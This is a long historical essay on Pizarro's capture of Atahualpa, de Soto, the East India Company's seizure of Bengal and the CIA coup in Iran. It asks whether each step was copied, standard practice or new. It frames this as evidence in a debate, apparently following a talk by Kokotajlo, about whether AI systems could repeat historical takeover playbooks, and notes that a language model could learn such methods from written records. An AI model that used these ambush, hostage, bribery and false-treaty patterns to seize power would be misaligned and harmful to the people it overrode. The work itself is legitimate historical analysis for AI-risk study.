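The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died in the mid-1520s. Lakeman's essay *Conquest of the Incas*, based largely on Kim MacQuarrie's history, attributes his death to smallpox that had spread from Spanish settlements to the north. Two of his sons, Huascar in Cuzco, the capital, and Atahualpa in Quito, then fought over the succession. Pizarro found Tumbez in ruins, and local people blamed a great pestilence and a war. The epidemic seems to have reached Peru before the conquerors and helped cause the division they exploited, whereas in Mexico it struck after Cortés had made his main alliances.

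Exploiting such a division was standard practice, but Pizarro approached the winning side. As he marched inland, Atahualpa's messengers told him that their generals had defeated and captured Huascar. Pizarro congratulated them and offered to help Atahualpa in his wars. He also knew from the coastal lords how much people feared Atahualpa, whose army had killed thousands in their valleys.

Historians disagree about whether Atahualpa, whom Pizarro was about to capture, was the legitimate ruler. Covey regards him as a rebel governor with no legitimate claim, and thinks Pizarro knew this before reaching Cajamarca. Herring, in *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire*, points out that the people who called Atahualpa a usurper were his defeated rivals and the Spaniards who had killed him, and that the Spaniards would be guilty of regicide if he was a king. Inca successions were often violent, and Atahualpa's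 generals considered him the rightful ruler. For describing this step, his legitimacy matters less than the fact that tens of thousands of soldiers obeyed him.

### The invitation and the requerimiento

The Spaniards reached Cajamarca late on Friday 15 November 1532 and found it almost deserted. An army that they estimated at 40,000 or more was camped across the valley. Pizarro sent Hernando de Soto there with about twenty horsemen, and then his brother Hernando with twenty more, to invite Atahualpa to a meeting. Atahualpa gave the envoys maize beer, which according to Covey was an Inca sign that the strangers were now his subjects, and promised to come the next day. While the envoys made friendly speeches, their companions in the town began setting up guns and hiding horsemen in the buildings around the square.

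Atahualpa arrived near sunset in a litter. Covey describes the escort as an unarmed bodyguard that sang as it cleared the road, but Xeres writes that the men at the front hid slings and stones under their tunics. The square looked empty. Then Vicente de Valverde, a Dominican friar, came out with an interpreter and a religious book.

Herring identifies what followed as the requerimiento, a legal demand that Spanish commanders had to make before they attacked. *Islands of the Ocean Sea*, an essay on the document, explains its legal basis. After another Dominican, Antonio de Montesinos, preached against the conquerors' cruelty in 1511, King Ferdinand assembled theologians and lawyers to establish what right Spain had to rule in the Americas. One school of church lawyers held that infidels had no valid claim to their lands. Ferdinand's lawyers followed another school, which went back to a thirteenth-century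 pope and accepted that infidels could lawfully own and rule land. Spain therefore needed a cause for war, and in 1512 the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios supplied one. He argued that all Christians had a right to preach the gospel, so a people that refused to hear it gave lawful grounds for attack.

His text begins by saying that God put Saint Peter in charge of all peoples and that one of Peter's successors gave these lands to the Spanish monarchs. It threatens listeners who refuse or delay accepting this with war, slavery and the seizure of their goods, and says the resulting deaths will be their own fault. According to the essay, some accounts trace the formula to Muslim demands for conversion in the eighth century. People laughed at it from the start. After the first reading was met with silence and then arrows, the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo suggested that his commander,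 Pedrarias Dávila, keep the paper until they had an Indian in a cage who could learn it at leisure.

Valverde may not have gone through the whole text. In Xeres's version, he says only that he has come to teach what is in the book, and asks Atahualpa to be the Christians' friend. Atahualpa threw the book down and demanded the return of cloth that the Spaniards had taken from his storehouses. If Herring's identification is right, the step was *copied* from a written text with a known author. Pizarro had lived for years under Pedrarias, whose expedition brought that text to the Americas. This step did the least to capture Atahualpa. It was meant mainly for an audience in Europe, and the attack would probably have gone much the same way without it.

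### The ambush and its three possible sources

Pizarro's force, 168 men by the usual count, attacked at his signal. The guns fired, horsemen charged out of the buildings, and Pizarro pushed through to Atahualpa's litter with a few men, who killed its bearers until it fell. He had ordered his men to take Atahualpa alive, and he hurt his own hand protecting him. Xeres says that the attack lasted about half an hour, that 2,000 people died, and that no Inca raised a weapon against a Spaniard. Herring puts the dead at five or six thousand and describes guards who fought to keep hold of their ruler.

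Diamond says Pizarro explicitly modelled the ambush on Cortés's strategy, but the passage, which PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* reprints, cites no document in support. Lakeman also thinks Pizarro used the conquest of Mexico as a model, but Pizarro couldn't read, and Lakeman says only that he had "somehow absorbed" the written accounts. The nearest thing to evidence is Xeres's report that, shortly before Cajamarca, Pizarro told Atahualpa's envoy that the emperor Charles's captains "have fought and taken much greater Lords". Pizarro may have meant Moctezuma, but he named nobody.

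Herring describes the invitation as a ploy that European slavers and bush fighters in the Americas had used for decades. They lured a leader into close quarters, then captured or killed him by surprise, leaving his followers without direction. The earlier captures and killings on Hispaniola fit this description well. Lakeman recounts that Pizarro came to the Caribbean at 24 and spent the next quarter century on expeditions of this kind. His men were familiar with them too. Lockhart's *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972), a collective biography of the 168, treats them as a reasonable sample of the Spaniards then on expeditions all over the Indies.

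Covey looks to Spain for precedents. Knights in medieval Iberia held noble prisoners for ransom, and Pizarro's men knew the practice from ballads about heroes such as El Cid. More recently, Spanish forces had captured King Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII had surrendered to Charles's soldiers during the sack of Rome in 1527. Both made concessions and went free. The Spanish also considered both men "greater Lords" than Atahualpa, so Pizarro's boast fits Covey's explanation as well as Diamond's.

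Pizarro would have learned something different from each source. A slaver's ruse ends with the captive dead or on a ship, and a ransom ends when the money arrives and the prisoner goes home. Only the Mexican story, as Cortés told it, includes keeping a ruler alive so that his subjects go on obeying. Pizarro held Atahualpa for more than eight months, let him keep his court, and had him send to Cuzco for gold. This resembles what Cortés described, but it also resembles what Pizarro himself had done at Puná and in the Chira valley, and the evidence for that connection is better. According to Xeres, Pizarro told Atahualpa on the evening of the capture about the island chief he had captured and set free.

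The lure and the ambush were therefore *standard practice*. Governing through the captive has an *earlier parallel* in Mexico and a closer one in Pizarro's own recent experience. It could be relabeled *copied* if a letter or testimony from before November 1532 showed somebody on the expedition proposing to repeat what Cortés had done to Moctezuma.

Atahualpa, not the Spaniards, may have first proposed the ransom. Xeres writes that Atahualpa, afraid that the Spaniards would kill him, offered to fill a room 22 feet by 17 with gold to halfway up the wall, and then twice over with silver. The Iberian custom Covey describes still explains why Pizarro's men found the offer natural.

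### Books or talk

Diamond argued that Pizarro, though illiterate, belonged to a literate tradition that gave the Spaniards a record of human behaviour going back several thousand years. Atahualpa had never heard of an invasion from overseas. Diamond thought this difference encouraged Pizarro to set his trap and Atahualpa to walk into it.

Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk objected that the example doesn't support the conclusion. They argued that the conquest of Mexico was recent and famous, and many people had taken part, so Pizarro would have known its outline even if no Spaniard had been able to write. One commenter also doubted that most of world history was much use to a conquistador.

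Pizarro's illiteracy is weaker evidence than it looks, since other people could read to him. His men included clerks, and Xeres knew enough history to open his account by comparing the Spaniards with the Greeks and Romans. But Xeres makes the comparison to glorify the conquest, and it doesn't explain any of Pizarro's decisions.

Moctezuma's capture was both in print and widely talked about, so it can't show whether Pizarro learned from books or from talk. Better evidence would be a decisive step that he could have found only in books, or a consistent difference in results between captains who could read and captains who couldn't. The two conquests provide a little evidence of this kind. The steps that most clearly came from writing were Cortés's use of Castilian law in Mexico and the requerimiento in Peru, and both were for the benefit of Spanish authorities. The Spaniards seem to have learned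 the methods that worked against Moctezuma and Atahualpa through experience and talk. A language model learns from a written record, so it could learn these methods only because people like Xeres wrote them down afterwards.

Diamond's claim about Atahualpa is also doubtful. Atahualpa hardly needed books to know that an enemy might seize a ruler, because his own generals had just seized Huascar. The chronicler Pedro de Cieza de León, who was not an eyewitness, wrote that Atahualpa was planning an ambush of his own. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* recounts Cieza's version, in which Atahualpa meant to pretend that his men were too frightened to meet the Spaniards unless they tied up their horses and dogs, and then to attack from hiding. If Cieza is right, Atahualpa and Pizarro had thought of much the same trick.

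### From the execution to Cuzco

After the gold arrived, Pizarro had a notary record that Atahualpa had fulfilled his promise. Sancho reports that the same proclamation announced that Atahualpa would remain a prisoner until more Spaniards came. Soon afterwards Pizarro accused him of summoning an army from Quito and had him strangled. Covey finds little evidence for the charge. Herring dates the execution to 26 July 1533. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* gives 29 August, which is hard to reconcile with the Spaniards' departure from Cajamarca on 11 August.

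That article suggests Pizarro had learned from Cortés's experience with the last Aztec emperor, Cuauhtémoc, that a captive of that rank was bound to become a focus of resistance. Cortés had spared Cuauhtémoc in 1521 and later hanged him on a false charge. The article adds that if Pizarro had had access to Machiavelli's work, he could have cited its advice that a prudent ruler breaks promises that have become inconvenient. Pizarro needed neither precedent nor advice for the execution, because he had burned a chief in the Chira valley the year before and left another in charge.

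The same is true of the next step, installing a client Inca. Within days Pizarro presented one of Atahualpa's brothers to the assembled lords, and they accepted him. About fifty chiefs took turns raising the Spanish royal standard while a scribe wrote down their names. When the new Inca died a few months later, at Jauja on the road to Cuzco, Pizarro let the lords from Cuzco hope for a successor of their own and told Atahualpa's captive general that he favoured Atahualpa's son. Sancho, who admired this, says Pizarro did not intend to keep his promise to the general.

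Local allies made the march possible, and relying on them was standard practice. The people of Jauja celebrated when the Spaniards arrived because they expected the Spaniards to drive out Atahualpa's army, which had burned much of the town. They pointed out hidden soldiers and helped kill them. Pizarro took Cuzco on 15 November 1533, a year to the day after he had first seen Atahualpa's camp.

Seed observes in *Failing to Marvel* that generations of historians have made the encounter in the square at Cajamarca the dramatic centre of the conquest. Covey argues that the Spaniards there violently betrayed negotiations that were still going on, and understood that they had neither fought a battle nor conquered an empire. They had taken a hostage and collected treasure, and they then needed an Inca whom the nobility would accept. The idea of a decisive victory came from later writers. Inca generals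 fought for about a year to retake Cuzco in 1536 and 1537, and Herring notes that the last independent Inca ruler gave up only in 1572. Kokotajlo used Pizarro to show how fast a small force can take over. The capture was fast, but secure control, the last step in the chain, took forty years and a great many more Spaniards.

### De Soto in North America

Hernando de Soto certainly knew Pizarro's methods first-hand, because he led the first embassy to Atahualpa and was one of the cavalry captains in the ambush. He went home rich, obtained a royal licence to conquer Florida, as Spaniards called the whole south-east of North America, and landed there in May 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses. His force was over three times the size of Pizarro's at Cajamarca. He even found a good interpreter, a Spaniard who had lived among the local people for about a decade.

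As he marched, de Soto seized the chief of one territory after another and used each as a hostage to obtain food and porters. In 1540 he carried off the woman who ruled Cofitachequi, in what is now South Carolina, but she escaped. That October, in what is now Alabama, he detained a chief named Tascalusa, who accompanied him to the fortified town of Mabila, where warriors were waiting inside the houses. The Spaniards won the battle and burned the town, but lost much of their baggage and many horses. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542. About half of his men reached Mexico the following year, without having founded any settlements.

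The most likely explanation is again the kind of state De Soto was dealing with. In Peru a captive's orders could be carried a long way. Atahualpa told Pizarro that relays of runners took a message from Cajamarca to Cuzco in five days, and on their march the Spaniards had passed the roads, garrisons and full storehouses that made his orders effective. De Soto's captives ruled chiefdoms. Their orders were obeyed for only a few days' march, after which he had to capture somebody else, and none of them had a treasury like the one in Cuzco. Montejo's difficulties in Yucatán had much the same cause, but he had not been present at Moctezuma's capture. De Soto had been present at Atahualpa's and had more men to repeat it with, but neither advantage made up for the lack of an empire.

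Another difference is that Pizarro founded a town near the coast and left about fifty-five settlers there before he went inland, while De Soto kept moving in search of a richer country. De Soto therefore skipped a step, as well as choosing a worse place to try the others. He had a practical reason to take hostages, since doing so kept his army supplied for long stretches, but in the region he chose it could do little more than get him to the next town.

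## The East India Company in Bengal, 1756 to 1765

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II gave the East India Company, a London trading company, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in eastern India. This right, the diwani, brought in enough money to pay for an army. Nine years earlier the company had lost Calcutta, its main settlement in the region, after a siege of a few days. The company had shareholders, directors and a royal charter that let it raise troops and make war in India, but it had earned its income mainly from trade.

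The Company's officers wrote to one another constantly, and Parliament later questioned them, so there is much better evidence of what they were thinking than for Cortés or Pizarro, though most of it comes from the winners. Malcolm, in *The Life of Robert, Lord Clive* (1836), prints many letters by Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, and defends him on almost every point. If Watts, the Company's agent at the court of Bengal, did write *Memoirs of the Revolution in Bengal, Anno Dom. 1757* (1760), he was just as partial, praising his own sagacity in the third person.

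### Trading posts, sepoys and the loss of Calcutta

Fortifying a coastal trading post had been *standard practice* since the Portuguese conquests. Conquest by a company had an *earlier parallel* in the Dutch East India Company, which conquered the Banda Islands in the 1620s and in 1705 won land and trading rights in Java by helping one claimant to a throne against another.

Sepoys, Indian infantry drilled in the European way, were a more recent development. In 1746 a small French force that included sepoys routed the much larger army of the Nawab of the Carnatic, the region around Madras. (A nawab was a provincial governor who in theory served the Mughal emperor.) The English soon raised sepoys too, and by 1756 this was standard practice for both companies. Malcolm compares a drilled battalion among untrained opponents to a giant with a thousand hands. He attributes the early European victories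 to this advantage rather than to any lack of courage on the other side.

In April 1756 Siraj-ud-Daula, who was in his early twenties, succeeded his grandfather Alivardi Khan as Nawab of Bengal. The British and French were both strengthening their forts for a war with each other, and he ordered them to stop. The British carried on, and in June he took Calcutta, where the garrison of a few hundred had too few drilled troops to hold the city. In the *Report from the select committee* of the House of Commons, Charles Manningham, who had been third in the Calcutta council, said that he knew of nothing the Company's servants had done to anger the government. That is hard to believe, since they had also sheltered the Nawab's subjects from him and sold Indian merchants the use of the Company's exemption from customs.

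The Company's council at Madras sent Clive with about 900 Europeans and 1,500 sepoys in a naval squadron under Admiral Charles Watson. They retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757. A month later Clive attacked the Nawab's camp in thick fog, and the Nawab agreed to a treaty that restored the Company's privileges and allowed it to fortify Calcutta. Using a fleet to recover a lost port was standard practice, and the Company could have stopped after the treaty if it had wanted only its trade back.

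Britain and France were now at war, and the French had a fort upriver at Chandernagore. The British wanted the Nawab's permission before attacking it. Watts says he had won over the Nawab's secretary, who worded a letter to Watson so that it seemed to give permission. The British also bribed the governor of the nearest town to keep his troops out of the fight. Chandernagore fell in March, which removed the one European force that could have helped the Nawab.

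### Dupleix's method

The idea of ruling through a nawab came from the French. In 1749 Joseph François Dupleix, the governor of French India, lent troops to two Indian princes, one who claimed the Carnatic and one who claimed Hyderabad, the large state that was supposed to supervise it. Together they defeated and killed the Nawab of the Carnatic. Dupleix also made a secret deal with some of the commanders serving Hyderabad's ruler, Nasir Jang. When a French column attacked Nasir Jang's huge camp in December 1750, those commanders' troops stood aside, and one of the plotters shot him.

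When Dupleix's candidate for Hyderabad died soon afterwards, a French officer, Charles de Bussy, put another prince on the throne and stayed in Hyderabad with an army. In 1753 the prince assigned him the taxes of several coastal districts to pay for the army. Dupleix had therefore put together most of the chain that the English later used in Bengal: backing a claimant, winning over the ruler's commanders, installing a client ruler, replacing him when necessary, and paying the troops from his land revenue.

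Clive learned his trade by fighting this system. In 1751, with 280 Europeans and 300 sepoys, he seized Arcot, the capital of Dupleix's client in the Carnatic, and held it against a siege. The English backed their own candidate, Muhammad Ali, who eventually became Nawab, so Clive had helped to install a client ruler before he fought in Bengal.

Watts summarizes letters from the spring of 1757 in which Clive warned Siraj-ud-Daula against the French. He wrote that the French had made their nawabs grant them whole provinces, whereas the English had only lent money to theirs and wanted no land. On 2 May Clive sent Watts a draft treaty for the next Nawab of Bengal. One article asked for a tract of land with enough revenue to maintain a force of Europeans and sepoys, which would keep out the French and assist the government.

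Clive had just cited much the same arrangement as proof of French greed. This evidence is far better than any connecting Pizarro with Cortés, and it justifies labelling the use of a client ruler's land revenue to pay for troops *copied*. Clive learned of the practice through experience, having spent years fighting the army of one French client.

Dupleix had failed by then. His wars cost more than his clients' lands brought in, and in 1754 the French government recalled him. He had spent his own fortune on the policy, could not get it back from his company, and died in obscurity. The same steps worked for Clive, but Dupleix had tried them in poorer country and without lasting support from France.

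### Bengal's own precedent

The nobles and bankers of Bengal already knew how to replace a nawab without Dupleix's example. In 1740 Alivardi Khan, then deputy governor of Bihar, marched on his master, Nawab Sarfaraz Khan, killed him in battle and took his place. He then bought the emperor's approval with large payments to Delhi. Histories of Bengal usually say that Fatehchand, the head of the Jagat Seth banking house, was in the plot, but they rely on chroniclers who mostly wrote decades later, so his exact part is less certain than the battle.

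Watts writes that Alivardi seized power "in the usual Way, by a fortunate Audacity". The remark is useful because Watts negotiated the next such seizure, although he published it in a memoir three years afterwards. For the court of Bengal, then, a plot by a senior commander and the bankers against an unpopular young nawab was standard practice. Seventeen years after Alivardi's coup, the same banking house was involved again, and the commander was Alivardi's brother-in-law.

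### The agreement with Mir Jafar

By April 1757 many of the leading men in Murshidabad, the capital, wanted to be rid of Siraj-ud-Daula. A commander named Yar Latif Khan, whom the Jagat Seths supported, was the first to make the English an offer. Mir Jafar, the court's military paymaster, then made a similar one, and Watts recommended him as the abler and better connected of the two. In a footnote, Malcolm reports the belief that the Jagat Seths had suggested bringing in the English. He adds that Jean Law, who headed a French trading post near the capital, thought these bankers had helped the English more than anyone else had.

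The English had other choices. At about the same time the Peshwa, the chief minister of the Maratha confederacy in western India, wrote to propose a joint invasion of Bengal. He offered the Company twice the value of its losses and a monopoly of trade on the Ganges. Clive did not want a Maratha army in Bengal, and he suspected that the Nawab had forged the letter to test him, so he forwarded it to the Nawab. Doing so would look like friendship if the letter was genuine, and would show the Nawab no disloyalty if it was forged. Clive had worked out the result in both cases, which took more than learned habit.

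To calm the Nawab while the plot went forward, Clive sent his troops into quarters and wrote him what he called a soothing letter. Pizarro had similarly reassured Atahualpa before the ambush. In early June Watts entered Mir Jafar's house in a covered litter of the kind used to carry women, and Mir Jafar swore on the Koran to keep the treaty.

This step had precedents on both sides. Mir Jafar was a commander recruiting foreign troops for a palace coup of a familiar kind, while Clive, like Dupleix before him, was secretly winning over a ruler's commander and making him the client of a European company. Only the combination was new, and the conspirators at court probably didn't see what it involved. They seem to have expected a new nawab in return for a large payment.

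### The false treaty

Omichund, a rich Calcutta merchant, carried messages between Watts and the plotters. According to Malcolm, he threatened to tell the Nawab everything unless the treaty promised him thirty lakh rupees (a lakh is 100,000), about £375,000. Clive had two treaties drawn up, a real one that left Omichund out and a false one, meant only for him, that promised him twenty lakh. Watts was to tell him that a commission would make up the rest. Watson would not sign the false treaty, so someone else wrote Watson's name on it. The story goes that Omichund fainted and lost his mind when he learned the truth after the victory.

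Clive told Parliament that he would do it again a hundred times. Malcolm agrees that Omichund's threat left no good alternative. He is answering the historian James Mill, who called the trick treachery. The eighteenth-century historian Robert Orme doubted that Omichund would have carried out the threat, since he had money in English hands and good reason to fear Mir Jafar. Orme also thought that Omichund's lies to the Nawab had helped keep the plot secret. Watts's draft of 14 May already contained an article giving Omichund thirty lakh. This fits badly with Malcolm's account, in which Omichund made the threat only once everything was ready.

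Deceiving an ally with a promise had an *earlier parallel* in Peru, where Pizarro encouraged two rival parties to expect different emperors. The step is *new* if the description includes making a second copy of the treaty for one man to read, since no earlier example of that has come to light. This is the most original step in the chain, but it solved a side problem, because paying Omichund would have been expensive but would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

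### Plassey

Clive marched from Chandernagore on 13 June 1757 with about 3,100 men, 2,100 of them sepoys. Mir Jafar had meanwhile made a show of reconciliation with the Nawab and was sending Clive very little news. On 19 June Clive wrote to the committee in Calcutta that he would not cross the river towards the enemy without better proof of Mir Jafar's intentions. He thought he could bring about a revolution later as long as he kept his force intact, and he named the raja of Birbhum, the Marathas and the chief minister in Delhi as possible replacements for Mir Jafar. This counterfactual simulation shows that he was more attached to the type of plan than to Mir Jafar.

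Two days later Clive asked a council of war whether to attack without help or wait for an Indian ally. He voted first, for waiting, and a majority agreed with him. About an hour after the meeting he changed his mind and ordered the army across the river. Mir Jafar may have sent him an encouraging letter in the meantime.

At Plassey, on 23 June, Clive faced an army he later estimated at 15,000 cavalry, 35,000 infantry and more than forty cannon. Three of the Nawab's senior commanders, including Mir Jafar, were in the plot, and they commanded most of the army. The Nawab had also sent some of his best troops away because he feared an Afghan invasion. Clive's men sheltered in a mango grove behind mud banks and exchanged cannon fire with the part of the army that did fight. Clive planned to hold out until dark and attack the Nawab's camp at night.

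The day went differently. Rain soaked the Nawab's gunpowder, and a cannon shot killed his most loyal general. The Nawab panicked and begged Mir Jafar for help, and another plotter advised the Nawab to pull the army back. Major Kilpatrick, Clive's deputy, saw the retreat and advanced without orders. Clive reprimanded him, then took over the attack. The British even fired on Mir Jafar's division because they did not recognise it.

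Clive counted 22 dead on his own side and about 500 on the other. A report in the Gazette, the official London newspaper, said so few of the enemy died because they "only stood a Cannonading". Malcolm attributes Clive's success to the whole series of measures before the battle, and thinks it a mistake to credit the battle itself.

The French had earlier used the same method against Nasir Jang, attacking his large army after arranging for part of it to stand aside. Clive was serving in the Carnatic at the time and almost certainly heard about it. But no document shows him citing it, and his hesitation before Plassey suggests that he did not regard the result as settled. Kokotajlo's conclusion about small forces applies to Plassey only with a qualification, because the army of 50,000 that lost to a force of 3,100 had leading commanders who had already agreed to let it lose.

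### The payments and the replacement of nawabs

Mir Jafar refused to sit on the throne until Clive placed him there. Under the treaty he owed the Company and the inhabitants of Calcutta 177 lakh rupees, about £2.2 million at Watts's exchange rate. The treasury held only about 150 lakh, although Watts had once passed on an estimate of £40 million. There were also large presents for the army, the navy and the officials, and Clive valued his own at £160,000. Jagat Seth arbitrated, and Mir Jafar was to pay half at once and the rest over three years. Jagat Seth also promised to use his influence in Delhi to get the new Nawab recognised.

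Rewarding kingmakers and buying recognition from Delhi were both standard practice, but the sums were so large that the new Nawab began his reign in debt to the people who protected him. He needed their troops to make his provincial governors obey, and he had to pay the troops' costs whenever he called for them. On the first such expedition, Clive also obtained revenue assignments to cover the money still owed, as well as more land and the lease of the saltpetre monopoly in Bihar, and Watts noted with satisfaction that they had missed no opportunity.

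In 1760, after Clive had gone home, the Company's council in Calcutta replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over three districts to pay for its troops. Bussy had also replaced one client with another at Hyderabad, but the step worked less well in Bengal. Mir Qasim moved his capital away from Calcutta, trained soldiers in the European way and quarrelled with the English over their private trade, on which they paid no duties. In 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed the English traders' advantage. War followed, and the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne.

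Mir Qasim fled west and allied with the Nawab of Awadh and the emperor Shah Alam. In October 1764 the Company's army of about 7,000, mostly sepoys, defeated their much larger force at Buxar. A conspiracy had made up for the Company's small army at Plassey, but at Buxar its opponents fought, and it needed an army that could win by itself. The Company lost far more men than at Plassey. Beating a larger army with drilled infantry was *standard practice* by then.

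The emperor now had little to bargain with except his authority. Clive returned to Bengal in 1765 and agreed to pay him 26 lakh rupees a year for the diwani, the right to collect revenue. Clive told the directors to expect a clear gain of about £1.65 million a year, but much of the revenue went to the army. The diwan was an ordinary Mughal official who collected a province's revenue separately from its governor. The taxes Bussy collected for his troops are an *earlier parallel* for a European force living off an Indian state's revenue. The step is *new* if the description specifies a foreign company becoming the revenue officer of whole provinces.

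### Whether anyone planned it

The directors in London can't have planned the overthrow of Siraj-ud-Daula. A letter took around six months to reach them, and only about ten weeks passed between the first offers and the new Nawab's enthronement. Malcolm says their policy had been to avoid offending Indian rulers, because war was ruinous to trade, but in 1687, during an earlier war, the directors had written that they wanted enough revenue and military power to found a lasting English dominion in India. By the 1750s, though, nobody in London was directing an attempt to found one.

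The council at Madras told Clive's expedition to encourage any discontent or ambition it found among the Nawab's subjects, although in a popular version of the story his orders were to set up a modest trading post and keep out of local politics. Madras also told him repeatedly to bring his troops back. He disobeyed, relying on success to excuse him, much as Cortés had done. In April 1757 he wrote that it was hard to choose measures that people would not judge "according to our success".

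Clive's letters from that month show how quickly his aims changed. On 28 April he expected that a letter he had sent would reconcile the Nawab to the English. On 30 April he wrote that the Nawab "must be overset, or we must fall". He already knew about the conspiracy by then, so he was not improvising from nothing, but the letters don't read like those of someone carrying out a settled plan of conquest.

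After Plassey, Clive looked further ahead. In January 1759 he wrote to William Pitt, the minister running Britain's war, that 2,000 European soldiers would enable the Company to take Bengal for itself. He thought the emperor would agree in return for fifty lakh rupees a year. The court in Delhi had already asked him to take charge of collecting its share of the revenue as diwan, but he had declined for the time being to avoid alarming Mir Jafar. Pitt thought the plan practicable but doubted that Clive's successors could sustain it. Clive's secretary, John Walsh, told Pitt that if the government did nothing, the Company would eventually have to take Bengal for its own safety.

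Clive had proposed the last step, taking the diwani, in writing in 1759, six years before it happened, but the Company took its first steps in response to an attack on Calcutta. Clive was in England during the events that made the diwani possible. His successors fought Mir Qasim because their own arrangement with him had broken down, and the Company's victory at Buxar then put the emperor in a position to grant the diwani.

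Historians still disagree about how deliberate the conquest was. J. R. Seeley's remark of 1883, that Britain seemed to have conquered half the world "in a fit of absence of mind", is the best-known statement of the view that it was unplanned. P. J. Marshall emphasises Company men in Bengal who exploited a crisis in its politics. Sushil Chaudhury argues instead that the English drove the conspiracy and wanted conquest to rescue their private trade. The letters support Marshall's account of who made the first offer, but English agents wrote them and had good reason to say they had been invited.

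This disagreement has two consequences for the no-precedent claim. Clive did not need an example of a company taking over a province, because he never had to plan the whole route at once. He needed to plan only one or two steps ahead, and he had good examples of those steps. But this also makes Bengal weak evidence against Ruthenis, who doubted that current AI systems could keep to a long strategy. The chain continued partly because the Company stayed in Bengal, with its debts, troops and commercial interests, while the people in charge changed.

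### The Mughal war and Wadgaon

The Company had already fought the Mughal Empire once, from 1686 to 1690. Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the directors, sent ships and several hundred soldiers to force better terms of trade on the governor of Bengal and to seize the port of Chittagong. Mughal troops drove the English from their post at Hooghly to a fever-ridden island, where many died. The attempt on Chittagong failed, and a Mughal fleet landed troops who besieged Bombay on the west coast. The Company had to beg the emperor Aurangzeb's pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. It then received permission to return to Bengal, where it founded Calcutta.

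The earlier war against Aurangzeb only partly resembles that of 1757. The Company had fortified posts and a fleet in both, but in the earlier war it had no sepoy army and no allies at court. Aurangzeb was also still strong enough to punish it. After he died in 1707, provincial governors such as Alivardi made themselves nearly independent, and the emperor no longer sent an army against those who plotted against them.

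The expedition of 1778 is a much closer match. The Company's government in Bombay wanted to install Raghunath Rao, a claimant to the office of Peshwa, as its client in Pune, the Maratha capital. He had promised it territory in return for troops. In November it sent him towards Pune with nearly 4,000 men, most of them sepoys. The force was larger than Clive's, and the Company had twenty more years' experience of installing rulers.

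The Marathas refused to fight a pitched battle. They burned crops and villages ahead of the British column, which moved slowly with thousands of bullocks, and attacked its supplies. About twenty miles from Pune, the British commanders turned back. The Marathas surrounded them at the village of Wadgaon, and in January 1779 the commanders signed an agreement to hand over their client, Raghunath Rao, and return the territory that Bombay had taken since 1773. The Company's government in Calcutta rejected the agreement, and the war went on until 1782, but Raghunath Rao never took power.

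The main difference was that the British had no ally like Mir Jafar, who had commanded a third of the Nawab's army. A faction in Pune had supported Raghunath Rao and asked for British help, but its opponents arrested its leader in the summer of 1778, before the troops left Bombay. The leading Maratha commanders worked together. The Bombay force also had to haul its guns and supplies over the mountains, whereas boats had carried Clive's up a river to within reach of Murshidabad.

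Clive's expedition and the Bombay government's both fit the description "march on the capital with a friendly claimant." That description omits whether any of the defenders' commanders had agreed to change sides, the question that worried Clive most before Plassey. He was prepared to wait through the rainy season for an answer, while the Bombay government marched after its friends in Pune had already lost.

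## The CIA in Iran and Guatemala, and the failure in Cuba

Between 1953 and 1961 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to overthrow the governments of Iran, Guatemala and Cuba. The first two attempts succeeded and the third failed badly. The CIA's officers left memoirs, interviews and internal histories, whereas we can only infer what the Company's officers in Bombay remembered of Plassey when they marched on Pune. Several of the CIA officers who worked on Guatemala went on to plan the invasion of Cuba.

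The records still have large gaps. Koch (1998), in *Zendebad, Shah!*, a CIA history of the Iranian coup, reports that staff destroyed most of the operational files in 1962 to save space, thinking nobody would need them once the operation was over. Donald Wilber, who helped plan the coup, wrote an account in March 1954, which the agency issued internally as *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (Wilber 1969). The political scientist Mark Gasiorowski, in a commentary published by the National Security Archive (2000), points out that Wilber was not in Iran during the coup and had to rely on what participants told him. The State Department left the coup out of its first volume of documents on Iran in these years, but the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Iran, 1951–1954, Second Edition* (2018) includes 140 documents on it.

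### The plan for Iran

Mohammed Mossadeq became prime minister of Iran in April 1951 and nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, half of which belonged to the British government. Britain imposed an embargo, and Iran's oil exports almost stopped. In late 1952 British intelligence officers proposed that the CIA help them remove Mossadeq. The new Eisenhower administration agreed, largely because it feared that the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, would benefit from the disorder. Under the plan, the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, would replace Mossadeq with General Fazlollah Zahedi while army officers arrested anyone likely to resist.

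The CIA began with a press campaign. Its artists drew cartoons of Mossadeq, and its Tehran station lent a newspaper owner about $45,000 to make his paper cooperative. By early August some twenty local papers were attacking the prime minister. Agents also telephoned religious leaders with threats in the Tudeh's name and staged a sham bombing at one leader's house. This was *standard practice*, because the CIA had used covert propaganda in Italy's 1948 election and already had a network in Iran for use against the Tudeh.

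The payments were also familiar. Wilber records that the station had a budget of $1 million and separate permission to spend about $11,000 a week on members of the Majlis, the Iranian parliament. Britain's main agents, the Rashidian brothers, had long cultivated politicians, officers, clerics and street gangs.

Before the royal decrees, the Shah had already failed once to replace Mossadeq. In July 1952 Mossadeq resigned in a dispute over control of the army, and the Shah appointed Ahmad Qavam in his place. Mossadeq's supporters filled the streets for five days, 69 people died, and the Shah reappointed Mossadeq. Koch notes that Qavam could not organise crowds of his own and that the Shah would not use the army. A CIA study of April 1953 concluded that the Shah and Zahedi had a good chance if they could get the largest mobs into the streets and if much of the Tehran garrison refused Mossadeq's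 orders. Qavam had lacked both crowds and army support, though Wilber's description of the study does not mention him.

The Shah took weeks to sign. He suspected the British of plotting against him, so a Rashidian brother proved he spoke for London by having the BBC broadcast a phrase the Shah had chosen, a trick British agents had used in occupied France. When an American general came to persuade him, the Shah was afraid of microphones, so he dragged a table to the middle of a ballroom and sat on it to talk.

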